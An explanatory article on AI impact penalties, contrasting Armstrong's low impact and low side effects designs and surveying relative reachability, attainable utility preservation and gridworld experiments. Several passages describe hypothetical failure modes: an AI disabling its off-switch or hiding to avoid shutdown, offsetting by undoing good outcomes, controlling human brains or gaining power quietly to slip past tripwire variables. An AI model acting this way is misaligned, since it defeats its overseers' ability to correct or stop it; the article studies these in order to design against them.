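# Stuart Armstrong on Low Impact Versus Low Side Effects

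## Penalising an AI for changing the world

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI's reward or utility according to how much the AI changes the world. It is meant to keep a powerful AI from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Two designs use such a penalty. A low impact AI should leave the world almost as it would have been without the AI, except in ways its designers expressly allow. A low side effects AI may change the world greatly to reach its goal, but should avoid harmful changes that the goal does not require. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished the two in *Low impact versus low side effects* (2017), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum.

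Armstrong had already worked out the mathematics of low impact with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Its title page is dated 2015, but later papers often cite it as a 2017 work. Armstrong linked to it on 23 May 2017, ten days before the post, in a note called *Paper on reduced impact ideas*.

The paper opens with the ordinary goals of making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing one person's cancer. An AI of modest power would probably pursue these as its designers intended. A very powerful AI has more options, and the wording of the goals doesn't rule out the bad ones. It could stop all spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The paperclip goal is worse, because a naive version of it gives the AI a reason to seize the Earth's resources and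 then those of other planets.

The usual way to make an AI's goal safer is to add safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't make people less happy). The list has to grow as the AI's power grows, and a single omission may be disastrous. Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid the list by limiting how much the AI changes the world. If it barely changes anything, it barely changes what people care about, so even a crude goal becomes tolerable. The world might have a few more paperclips or a few fewer spam messages, but would otherwise stay as it was. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues gave a further reason to penalise change itself. The present state of the world partly reflects human preferences, so a random disruption is more likely to do harm than good.

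### The penalty term

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, such as the number of paperclips made or spam messages caught. R is the penalty function, which grows with the AI's impact on the world. The number μ sets how heavily impact weighs against the goal.

They require u to have an upper bound that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, and R to have none. In an earlier post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong used a u that runs from 0 to 1, where a single paperclip earns the full 1. The AI can always do nothing, which gives u = 0 and, ideally, R = 0, so U = 0. A plan beats doing nothing only if u exceeds μR, and since u never exceeds 1, the plan's impact must stay below 1/μ. If u had no bound, impact would have no such limit, because an AI that earned one unit per paperclip would accept any penalty for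 a plan that yielded enough paperclips. If R were bounded, further damage would add no penalty once a plan had reached the maximum.

Most later proposals have this same structure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the penalty into three parts that a designer can choose separately. The scale is Armstrong and Levinstein's μ, the baseline is the world or state to compare the actual one with, and the deviation measure is the formula for how far apart the two are.

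### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To define this precisely, they imagine the starting signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI compares two probability distributions over future worlds, one given X and one given ¬X. The near certainty of X does not affect the comparison, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is. The designers also put the AI in a sealed box to hide from people whether it is running, rather than to contain it, so that its mere existence does not make the two sets of worlds diverge.

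Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalised instead for any difference from the state of the world when it started would resist every change, including natural changes and those made by people. Later researchers mostly preferred the inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, or a stepwise variant that covers only the latest action. Lindner and colleagues note that the inaction baseline differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's, since an idle agent can still influence its surroundings by being there.

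Researchers still use the comparison with a world where the AI was never turned on. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) count deploying an agent as harmful if the resulting future is less valuable than a future without the agent. But they measure value by human preferences, and Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to limit an AI's impact without needing to know those preferences.

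### Twenty billion questions

Comparing the two sets of worlds directly is hopeless. Any act moves particles, the differences spread, and before long no world given X matches any world given ¬X atom for atom. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into coarse cells. They pick an enormous number of varied measurements: the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V_w for the list of values these variables take in a world w. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world, and the penalty is

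R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For every possible list of values, the AI estimates how probable that list is if the AI was turned on and if it stayed off. R is the largest gap between these two probabilities for any list. If some list has probability 0.02 with the AI off and 0.05 with it on, and no other list has a wider gap, R is 0.03.

Nobody needs to care about variables like those describing Io, because they serve as tripwires. With millions or billions of them, an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some. A few variables have to be left out because they depend too directly on X, such as the AI's own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use could be included, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

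The method also has to ignore accidental effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore tips a very close election to Alice over Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want this large effect to count, since any small event could have produced it. R leaves it out because it compares only what the AI can predict in advance. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the 2012 post where he first proposed the scheme, with "twenty million" questions, Armstrong explained that the AI must estimate each probability separately before subtracting. An AI may know that its activity will shift some hurricane, but if it has no idea where, its forecast for any given place is about the same with X as with ¬X.

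The formula has two problems. First, R is a difference between probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, even though the general framework sets no bound on it. If u runs from 0 to 1, any μ below 1 would then let a complete takeover of the world score better than doing nothing. Second, if the cells are so fine that every list of values is extremely improbable both with and without the AI, every gap is tiny, and R stays small even when the two futures have nothing in common. The measure still works against an AI that steers the world into a few particular outcomes, as a powerful optimiser would tend to do. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum might serve as well. The 2012 post used the sum of the gaps over all cells, which avoids the second problem.

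Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the 2012 post. An AI with a huge penalty over the state of the world might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and return every variable to its baseline value. Another commenter replied, using the ceiling described above, that the AI can always do nothing, so it would not choose such a plan as long as the plan's penalty reliably exceeded the maximum value of u. This seems right, provided that doing nothing incurs little penalty. Commenters went on to discuss whether even the switching of the AI's own transistors would, through chaos, raise the penalty. The reply was that such effects don't change the AI's predictions, which makes the scheme's safety depend on what the AI can't foresee.

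Armstrong and Levinstein offer other measures of impact. One is how much learning X would change the expected values of many different utility functions, compared with learning other facts. Under another, an AI is low impact if an ideal reasoner would need a great deal of data about the world some fifty years later to tell whether the AI had ever run.

### Getting useful work out of it

An AI that minimises R alone does nothing, so Armstrong and Levinstein spend much of the paper on how to get a low-impact AI to do something useful.

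The simplest idea is to start with a penalty weight μ so large that the AI stays idle, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The designers might lower μ in a million small steps while the AI stays idle, then find that the next step leads straight to dangerous action. Suppose a modest plan achieves u = 0.5 with R = 0.10, and a drastic plan achieves u = 1 with R = 0.15. As μ falls, the drastic plan becomes better than doing nothing at about 6.7, and the modest plan only at 5. By then the drastic plan is well ahead, so the AI never chooses the modest one. If the modest plan instead achieved u = 0.95, it would be the best choice for every μ between 1 and 9.5. This is why the goal needs a maximum that the AI can nearly reach by modest means.

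In practice, even the modest plan may have a large impact from the start. People would report that the AI had done something, comment on it, and perhaps change economic policy or the course of AI research as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that if acting at all has a large fixed impact, there may be no safe value of μ.

Recent training experiments show milder forms of the trade-off. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the task fell to zero task success in every run. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that damaged an absent team's work cut the rate of harm among trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Both penalties target specified faults, which is much easier than penalising change in general, so the fairly mild trade-off in the second experiment is weak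 evidence that a general impact penalty would also have a mild one.

A different approach is to exempt the AI's output. The AI sends a message O, and a random process stands ready to produce a message if the AI stays off, so that "O without the AI" has some probability, however small. The penalty then compares worlds that share the same message:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The message's consequences now appear on both sides of the comparison, so the AI isn't penalised for them. It is still penalised for effects it has by any other route. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message itself can be as dangerous as before. In *Reduced impact AI*, the 2013 post that introduced the channel, Armstrong described the result as more an AI with "no back channels" than one with a truly reduced impact.

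A stricter variant in the paper exempts a later announcement of success instead of the message. If the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, a random pick would also have found the best performer one time in a thousand, and the AI only makes that outcome more likely. This limits the AI to results that people had some reasonable chance of reaching anyway.

One proposal concerns an asteroid on its way to Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate, and her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the y-coordinate is wrong and the laser misses, so Alice can supply the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob supplies the y-coordinate, and his objective counts only worlds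 in which Alice is off. Since both are in fact on, the laser receives two correct coordinates and hits the asteroid.

This works only while neither AI can see the other. Two robots moving about in the world would soon meet, and each would have to act as though the other were switched off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined. They consider letting each AI derive general concepts of low impact that would carry over to the real situation, but they cannot rule out a concept such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which would pass every test that assumes the other AI is off. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made a more practical criticism in a comment on Armstrong's May 2017 note. She argued that designers with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could ask a safe mathematical oracle instead of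 using this scheme. Without such a model, the AI must work out the physics for itself, and "correct x-coordinate" may then reward some unintended way of influencing the world.

All these devices allow effects that someone anticipated, but good consequences usually spread further. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe a low impact AI that builds a house. The owner would normally move in, which would affect the owner's career and the local economy, and all of that counts as impact. The AI could therefore lower its penalty by keeping the owner out. Yudkowsky's reference page *Low impact* gives a grimmer version, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

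Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that "we don't actually want a low impact overall". People want a low negative impact, they argue, but nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. They found it easier to specify which good effects to allow, so they forbade nearly everything and made exceptions for those effects. A designer who wants an AI to cure cancer and let the cure change the world has to penalise only the bad changes, and must find a way to tell the AI which ones they are.

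## Armstrong's distinction between low impact and low side effects

Armstrong published the post on 2 June 2017, straight after a conversation with Victoria Krakovna about reducing an AI's side effects. He saw that her problem had much in common with low impact but differed from it in critical ways. Krakovna later worked on relative reachability, which measures impact by how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states of the world. By 2021 she was a research scientist at DeepMind (Daniel Filan, AXRP podcast, 2021).

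They share a formula. The designers choose a baseline and list a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars. Each variable gets a weight, and the penalty is the weighted sum of the changes:

R = Σ wᵢ |vᵢ − bᵢ|

Here vᵢ is a variable's value in the actual world, bᵢ is its value in the baseline, and wᵢ is its weight. Armstrong mentions that more complicated versions exist, but this one is enough for his argument. The designers choose the weights and the baseline, and a low impact AI needs different ones from a low side effects AI.

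### One degree on Venus

Suppose one of the variables is the average surface temperature of Venus, and it rises by one degree while the AI is at work. If the AI's task is to cure cancer without bad side effects, this hardly matters, because people would gladly accept the change in exchange for a cure. A properly trained AI should agree, giving high weights to human survival and happiness and a very low weight to the temperature of Venus.

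For a low impact AI, Armstrong calls the same warming "an utter disaster". Venus probably needs a higher weight than anything on Earth, including people. Only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so massive and so far away, so if Venus's temperature changes much, containment has already failed.

A variable's weight in a low side effects AI therefore reflects how much people care about that variable, whereas in a low impact AI it reflects how strongly a change in the variable would suggest that the AI has become too powerful.

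### A baseline that may be out of reach

A low impact AI can always reach its baseline by doing nothing. Armstrong says this makes the scheme closer to a no-impact measure, which is why it needs tricks such as the exempt output channel to do any useful work. But the designers have a clear idea of what they are asking for.

For a low side effects AI, the baseline might be a world, or a set of worlds, with no cancer and no terrible side effects. Nobody can be confident that the AI can reach it. If it can't, it has to choose among worlds that all miss the baseline in some way, and the weights determine how much of one failure it accepts to reduce another. People may not like or even understand that tradeoff.

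Armstrong's example is an AI that takes control of every human brain. It is penalised for changing a few variables, perhaps the amount of metal in people's heads, but it can then direct all human behaviour to keep everything else close to the baseline. He adds that manipulation and the creation of subagents are very hard to define, so designers can't easily rule out such plans.

### A worked illustration

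In this example with invented numbers, an AI has three plans. Plan A cures cancer and warms Venus by 1, Plan B cures cancer and harms people by 2, and Plan C does nothing. The cure changes cancer cases by 10. Each design's penalty is the sum of weight × change, measured from that design's own baseline.

| | Low side effects AI | Low impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | a world without cancer | the world if the AI does nothing |
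| Weight on people | 10 | 1 |
| Weight on cancer cases | 10 | 1 |
| Weight on Venus | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for plan A | 0.01 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
| Penalty for plan B | 20 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Penalty for plan C | 100 | 0 |

The low side effects AI prefers A, then B, then C, and the low impact AI prefers them in the reverse order.

In this example, the baseline determines whether the penalty favours acting at all, and the weights determine which cure it favours. Changing one at a time shows this. With the do-nothing baseline and the human-centred weights, the penalties are 100.01 for A, 120 for B and 0 for C, so the AI stays idle, though it would choose the harmless cure if it did act. With the cancer-free baseline and the heavy weight on Venus, the penalties are 1,000 for A, 2 for B and 10 for C, so the AI harms people to spare Venus.

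Suppose the AI's penalties are those in the low impact column, a cure earns it 1 on its ordinary goal, and the designers slowly lower the penalty weight μ. Plan B becomes better than doing nothing once μ falls below 1/12. Plan A never becomes the best choice, because it earns the same reward as B with a much higher penalty. The first cure the designers see is therefore plan B, which hurts people. A defender of low impact could reply that a genuine cure for cancer shouldn't warm Venus at all, and that an AI planning to do so is doing something the designers have missed. That seems fair, but the penalty still fails to prevent plan B unless hurting people also disturbs many other variables.

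The choice of baseline also affects how much damage the penalty can permit. If the ordinary goal is again worth at most 1, the low impact AI still accepts no penalty above 1/μ. For the low side effects AI, doing nothing carries a penalty of 100. A plan only has to score better than doing nothing, so the AI may accept any penalty up to 100 + 1/μ. The amount of harm it may do therefore increases with the severity of the original problem.

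Suppose that plan A is impossible, and that the best harmless treatment removes only seven of the ten units of cancer. The three remaining units give it a penalty of 30. Plan B's penalty is still only 20, so the low side effects AI chooses plan B, which cures everyone but harms people by 2. Whether this is the right decision depends on whether 10 was the right weight for harm to people. The designers had no reason to consider this while plan A was available.

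### Venus as an alarm

As Armstrong argues, an AI that warms Venus must be very powerful, but the converse is false. A very powerful AI could take over every government and bank on Earth without changing the temperature of other planets. Those temperatures would then add nothing to the penalty, even with a weight of 1,000.

This is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted so many tripwires, but they acknowledged that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set the variables to whatever values it liked. The tripwires therefore have to be triggered before the sweeping changes begin. In their research review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) similarly warn that even under a penalty on many variables, an AI that gains power becomes more capable of a large impact. An AI that gained power quietly, say by persuading people one at a time, might never trigger the tripwires.

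An impact measure can also give false alarms. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that Armstrong made in 2021. An AI might realise that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets by an amount it can estimate. Killing every human would be a trivial impact compared with moving that much mass. Armstrong and Levinstein's rule of ignoring unpredictable effects doesn't exclude this effect, because the AI can predict it. The argument weakens the claim that only an immensely powerful AI could affect another planet. Designers could exclude this case by counting only effects in the next few decades, but then the AI would have no reason to avoid slower damage.

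In his 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected to simple distance measures because random effects across the universe would dominate them, and nothing ties such a measure to events on Earth. Armstrong deliberately gives distant objects a dominant weight. This choice makes sense only if the weights serve as an alarm rather than a statement of what matters.

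The moon is a middle case. Naiff and Goel point out that its disappearance would count as a high impact even for people who don't care about the moon itself, because it would affect things they do care about. A low side effects AI would therefore need to give the moon substantial weight, but it could still ignore Venus, which has far less influence on human life.

### What a cure needs

A low side effects AI has to separate the changes its goal requires from the changes it doesn't, and curing cancer shows how hard this is. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky lists some ordinary consequences of a cure: people notice that they are well, hospitals lose income, and the world's population rises above what it would have been. Strictly speaking, the cure requires none of these, so an AI could cure cancer while preventing all three, but nobody wants that.

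Yudkowsky argues that the obvious remedy, exempting every consequence of the completed task, allows too much, because the cure might replicate and consume the biosphere, and that would be exempt too. People can tell the two sorts of consequence apart because they like one and dislike the other. But an AI that needs to know what people like no longer has the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

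Armstrong considers a test that makes no reference to values, under which the AI might be allowed the typical consequences of a finished task. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, and only a few release pink machines that copy themselves. He then gives the counterexample of someone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant. That person wants the AI to lean towards preventing any release of radioactivity, rather than allow the amount typical of a shutdown.

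A commenter on Turner's post, quoting an earlier paper of their own, preferred a causal test. It defines follow-on effects as those causally downstream of the goal's achievement, and allows the AI to cause those but few others. This seems better than judging by what is typical. If cancer vanished without any treatment, the population would still rise and hospitals would still lose income, but nothing would eat the biosphere. Under this test, the damage from the replicating cure therefore counts as an effect of the AI's method. The test would still permit harm that any cure would cause, such as the collapse of a town that depends on its cancer hospital, and the commenter allowed that it matches people's intentions imperfectly. It also requires a model of the world whose parts humans can recognise, and the commenter admitted that most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement.

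The baseline has the same problem. If the designers describe a world without cancer but leave its population at the old level, the AI has a reason to keep the population there. The designers therefore have to work out the consequences of the cure in advance and include them in the baseline.

### Other uses of the two terms

Few other writers distinguish low impact from low side effects as Armstrong does. *Low impact* defines a low impact agent as one meant to avoid disastrous side effects by trying to avoid large side effects in general. Like Armstrong's low impact AI, this agent measures its impact against the outcome of doing nothing, but its task may be to paint all cars pink, which is a large change. Lindner and colleagues also treat impact penalties as a way to reduce negative side effects.

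Naiff and Goel want an AI to achieve something while doing as little else as possible. They take their example task from Yudkowsky, who asked for an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and does nothing else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is closer to Armstrong's low side effects, since Amodei and colleagues see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A proposal's weights and baseline are a more reliable guide than its name to which of Armstrong's designs it resembles.

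### Winning a war

Nobody commented on Armstrong's post on the Alignment Forum, so the published responses address the wider question of what such penalties are good for. Turner's 2018 post led to one of the more useful exchanges. He proposed whitelisting, in which designers show an AI examples of acceptable changes to objects and penalise it for all other changes. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, the whitelisted agent reached every goal without side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The worlds were tiny and contained only objects the agent could classify, so the result is weak evidence about larger environments.

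In the comments under *Worrying about the Vase*, a reader doubted that avoiding side effects would matter in the long run, because users will give AIs tasks such as "make money" or "win this war", which can't be done without many side effects. To win a war acceptably, an AI must spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, but it can't value civilian lives so highly that human shields become an unbeatable tactic. This takes a detailed model of the user's values. An AI with such a model could also do smaller tasks safely without a separate penalty for side effects.

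The reply was that the designers may not know whether the AI has the right values, so an impact penalty would be an extra precaution, like an off switch. Large side effects also tend to come with extreme plans, so a penalty limits the risk from an AI whose goal is slightly wrong. The reader took this to mean that minimising impact is a backup safety measure, and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presents avoiding side effects as a primary one.

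The reader's objection is strong against a low side effects AI, because the weights it would need for a war would amount to most of a theory of how to fight one justly. The objection is weaker against a low impact AI, which needs no such theory. But a low impact AI would not win the war, because victory is a very large departure from the do-nothing baseline, and exempting victory from the penalty would also exempt most of the damage. Another commenter thought "win this war" was too hard to formalise and suggested giving the AI specific military objectives instead. That may be the best available answer, though people would still have to decide which objectives are worth their consequences.

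Whether Armstrong's distinction matters in practice depends on what the penalty is for. By August 2019, alignment researchers had at least four purposes in mind. One was to restrain an AI that is still learning human values, and to relax the penalty as its evidence improves. This calls for low impact, because weights based on human values would depend on knowledge the AI still lacks. Another was to keep a model from affecting the outside world during training. Even a strict no-impact measure would be enough for this, since nobody needs useful work from the model yet.

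The third purpose was to limit a deployed AI that answers questions or carries out a single task, and the right design varies with the task. A spam filter could be a low impact AI with a few exceptions. An AI meant to buy humanity time to make more ambitious systems safe would have to change the world a great deal, so it would need the low side effects design, with all its problems over weights and baselines. A heavily restricted AI may also lose out commercially to competitors that have no penalty. The last purpose was to clarify the concepts, which requires neither design, and Armstrong's post is a small contribution to that.

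In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner distinguished the practical problem of side effects in present or near-future systems from a more ambitious hope that an AI without a perfect objective might still do something pretty good while not changing the world too much. That hope had motivated him more when he began the research, but by 2021 he was less excited about its prospects.

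## Where relative reachability and attainable utility preservation fall

The two best-known impact penalties appeared within two years after Armstrong's post. Relative reachability, Krakovna's measure, penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an agent has changed its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Armstrong's two questions apply to both: how much does each kind of change count, and what does the penalty compare the world with?

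### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Write Reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the quickest route takes n steps, Reach(x, y) = γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and an unreachable state scores 0. With γ = 1, every reachable state scores 1, however far away it is. The deviation measure is

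d(c; b) = (1/N) Σ_y max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(c, y), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and y runs over all N possible states. The formula averages the losses in reachability and counts gains as zero, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase would still receive a penalty for losing the sushi. At each step the agent receives r − βd, where r is its task reward and β is the weight on the penalty d.

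Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals it doesn't have to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could still collect under that function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

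r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, and the agent could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. If pushing a crate changes these values to 6 and 12, PENALTY is 4 + 2 = 6 and SCALE is 20. With λ = 0.67, the push lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2. The formula divides by SCALE because the units of a reward function are arbitrary.

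Neither formula contains any information about what people care about. Relative reachability gives equal weight to every state, not to every object. For example, a room with a crate that can stand in 50 places and an heirloom that is either whole or broken has 100 states. With γ = 1, breaking the heirloom puts 50 of them out of reach, so d = 0.5. Wedging the crate permanently into a corner puts 98 out of reach, so d = 0.98. The agent's penalty for wedging the crate is therefore nearly twice its penalty for breaking the heirloom.

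Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a similar fault. Its AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste but is harmless. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it only brings the plant closer to shutting down. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would move relative reachability closer to Armstrong's low side effects AI.

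Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable, not only for becoming less so. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent in a factory that expects its designers to switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides, it keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding, since hiding leaves the agent with more options than shutdown would.

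This makes AUP more like the low impact AI than relative reachability is. Armstrong used Venus as a sign of great power, whereas AUP is meant to measure that power directly. A takeover on Earth would make an AI far better at pursuing most goals, so AUP should register it even when the Venus variable misses it.

### What a large reward can buy

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate their penalty with two cases. In one, an agent has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path, and in the other, it has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs makes half of all states unreachable, that β = 0.4, and that the agent is penalized once for each change. The penalty is then 0.2 in both cases. If the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 0.1, the agent walks around the vase. If the omelette is worth 1, the agent makes it, for a net gain of 0.8.

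The penalty doesn't distinguish between breaking the eggs, which is necessary, and breaking the vase, which isn't. The agent treats them differently only because of the task reward, since it can avoid breaking the vase with little loss of reward but has no alternative to breaking the eggs. If the agent were in more of a hurry and the shortcut were worth 0.3, it would break the vase, even though doing so would still be unnecessary.

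Since d never exceeds 1, the penalty for one change never exceeds β, which is 0.4 in this example. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. The agent would choose a plan that gives 0.5 more reward than the alternatives, even if it made every other state unreachable. Armstrong and Levinstein guarded against this in U = u − μR by requiring u to be bounded and R to be unbounded. Relative reachability has a bounded penalty, and its general definition doesn't bound the reward.

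Designers could restore a ceiling by capping the reward. If a task earns at most 1 and β = 1.5, the agent will refuse any single change that removes more than two thirds of its options, but will still make the omelette despite a penalty of 0.75. AUP had such a ceiling in its first experiments. Reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. PENALTY therefore equalled SCALE, and the agent received 1 − λ. With λ above 1, it never finished the task.

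### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which gives an agent a reason to resist changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this resistance interference and illustrate it with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a hungry person waits at the end of the belt for sushi. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first.

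The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But it creates another incentive, called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step that the vase is intact. To avoid further penalties, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate unchanged.

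Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs no further penalty. Delayed damage needs separate treatment, because if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The remedy is to compare a simulation in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start.

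By 2021 Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. She gave AXRP the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the default outcome is that it stays open, which may let in wind or burglars. People would want the agent to close the door behind it, but under the stepwise baseline closing it counts as a departure from the default. Some offsetting is therefore good. She preferred to return to the original inaction baseline and fix the vase problem in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact.

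Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept other harm, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They also point out that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues themselves noted that an agent driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the penalty compares the spill with the crash that doing nothing would cause.

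All three baselines differ from the one Armstrong described for a low side effects AI, which already includes success. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that designers might reset the baseline when the agent completes its task. This would bring the baseline close to Armstrong's, but she called the idea "a bit hacky" and had no good answer for which consequences of success the agent should leave alone.

### Many small steps

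A stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for each change, but it doesn't cap the total change. Suppose each of 100 possible actions permanently removes 1% of the original options and earns a reward of 0.01. With β = 0.4, the penalty for each action is 0.004, so the agent takes all 100. It ends up with a total reward of 1, a total penalty of 0.4, and no options left. Under the original inaction baseline, the agent would incur the 0.004 penalty for each loss again at every remaining step. Only the last two actions would then be worth taking, and 98% of the options would survive.

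AUP has a further weakness because it recalculates SCALE in every state. Suppose an agent becomes a hundred times better at every auxiliary goal in a single action. PENALTY/SCALE is then 99, which subtracts about 66 from its reward when λ = 0.67. If the agent instead improves by 1% per action, each action subtracts 0.0067, and it reaches the same level after about 463 actions, for a total of about 3.1. The example suggests that AUP is weakest against gradual gains in power, although real auxiliary values wouldn't grow this smoothly, since they already include opportunities the agent could take later.

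Designers could keep SCALE at its initial value, which would make the penalty for the slow route as large as the penalty for the fast one. They could also stop the agent once its accumulated penalties reached a fixed threshold. That would restore the limit on total impact that a low impact AI needs.

### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested both methods in gridworlds, small boards where a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues compared three deviation measures: relative reachability, a version of AUP's measure, and plain unreachability, which is 1 − Reach(c, b) and measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. The agents learned over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent.

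They used the sushi and vase worlds and a third with a box in the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. These combinations failed:

| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | relative reachability, AUP's measure | none | none |
| Vase | none | discounted unreachability; relative reachability if discounted or if it counted gains; AUP's measure if it counted gains | none |
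| Box | unreachability | unreachability | unreachability |

A version of AUP's measure that counted only losses gave mixed results in the vase world with the inaction baseline. Unreachability failed in the box world because the agent can't restore the original layout whichever way it pushes the box, so both pushes incur the maximum penalty of 1. Its success with the sushi means little, because the agent can't get back to the start there either, so the penalty is constant and doesn't affect its choices. Krakovna later described this as an artifact of the gridworld.

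Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds. In Options, the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, and in Damage, it could bump into a person. In Correction, it could disable an off-switch. In Offset, it could rescue a vase, and in Interference, it could block a pallet on its way to a person. An agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for the side effect, though it did not observe this penalty. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random and set λ to 0.67. An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, failed Correction and Offset.

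This result supports two of AUP's design choices, the stepwise baseline and counting gains, more than AUP as a whole. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted both.

They also tested a model-free version, which learns from experience without simulating the future, and averaged its performance over 50 trials. It passed every test except Correction, where it disabled the off-switch. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling it at once is worth 250, while doing nothing for one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable it on the next. The penalty is therefore 1 on a scale of 249, which is negligible. A planning agent instead compares staying on with being shut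 down, a difference of 250.

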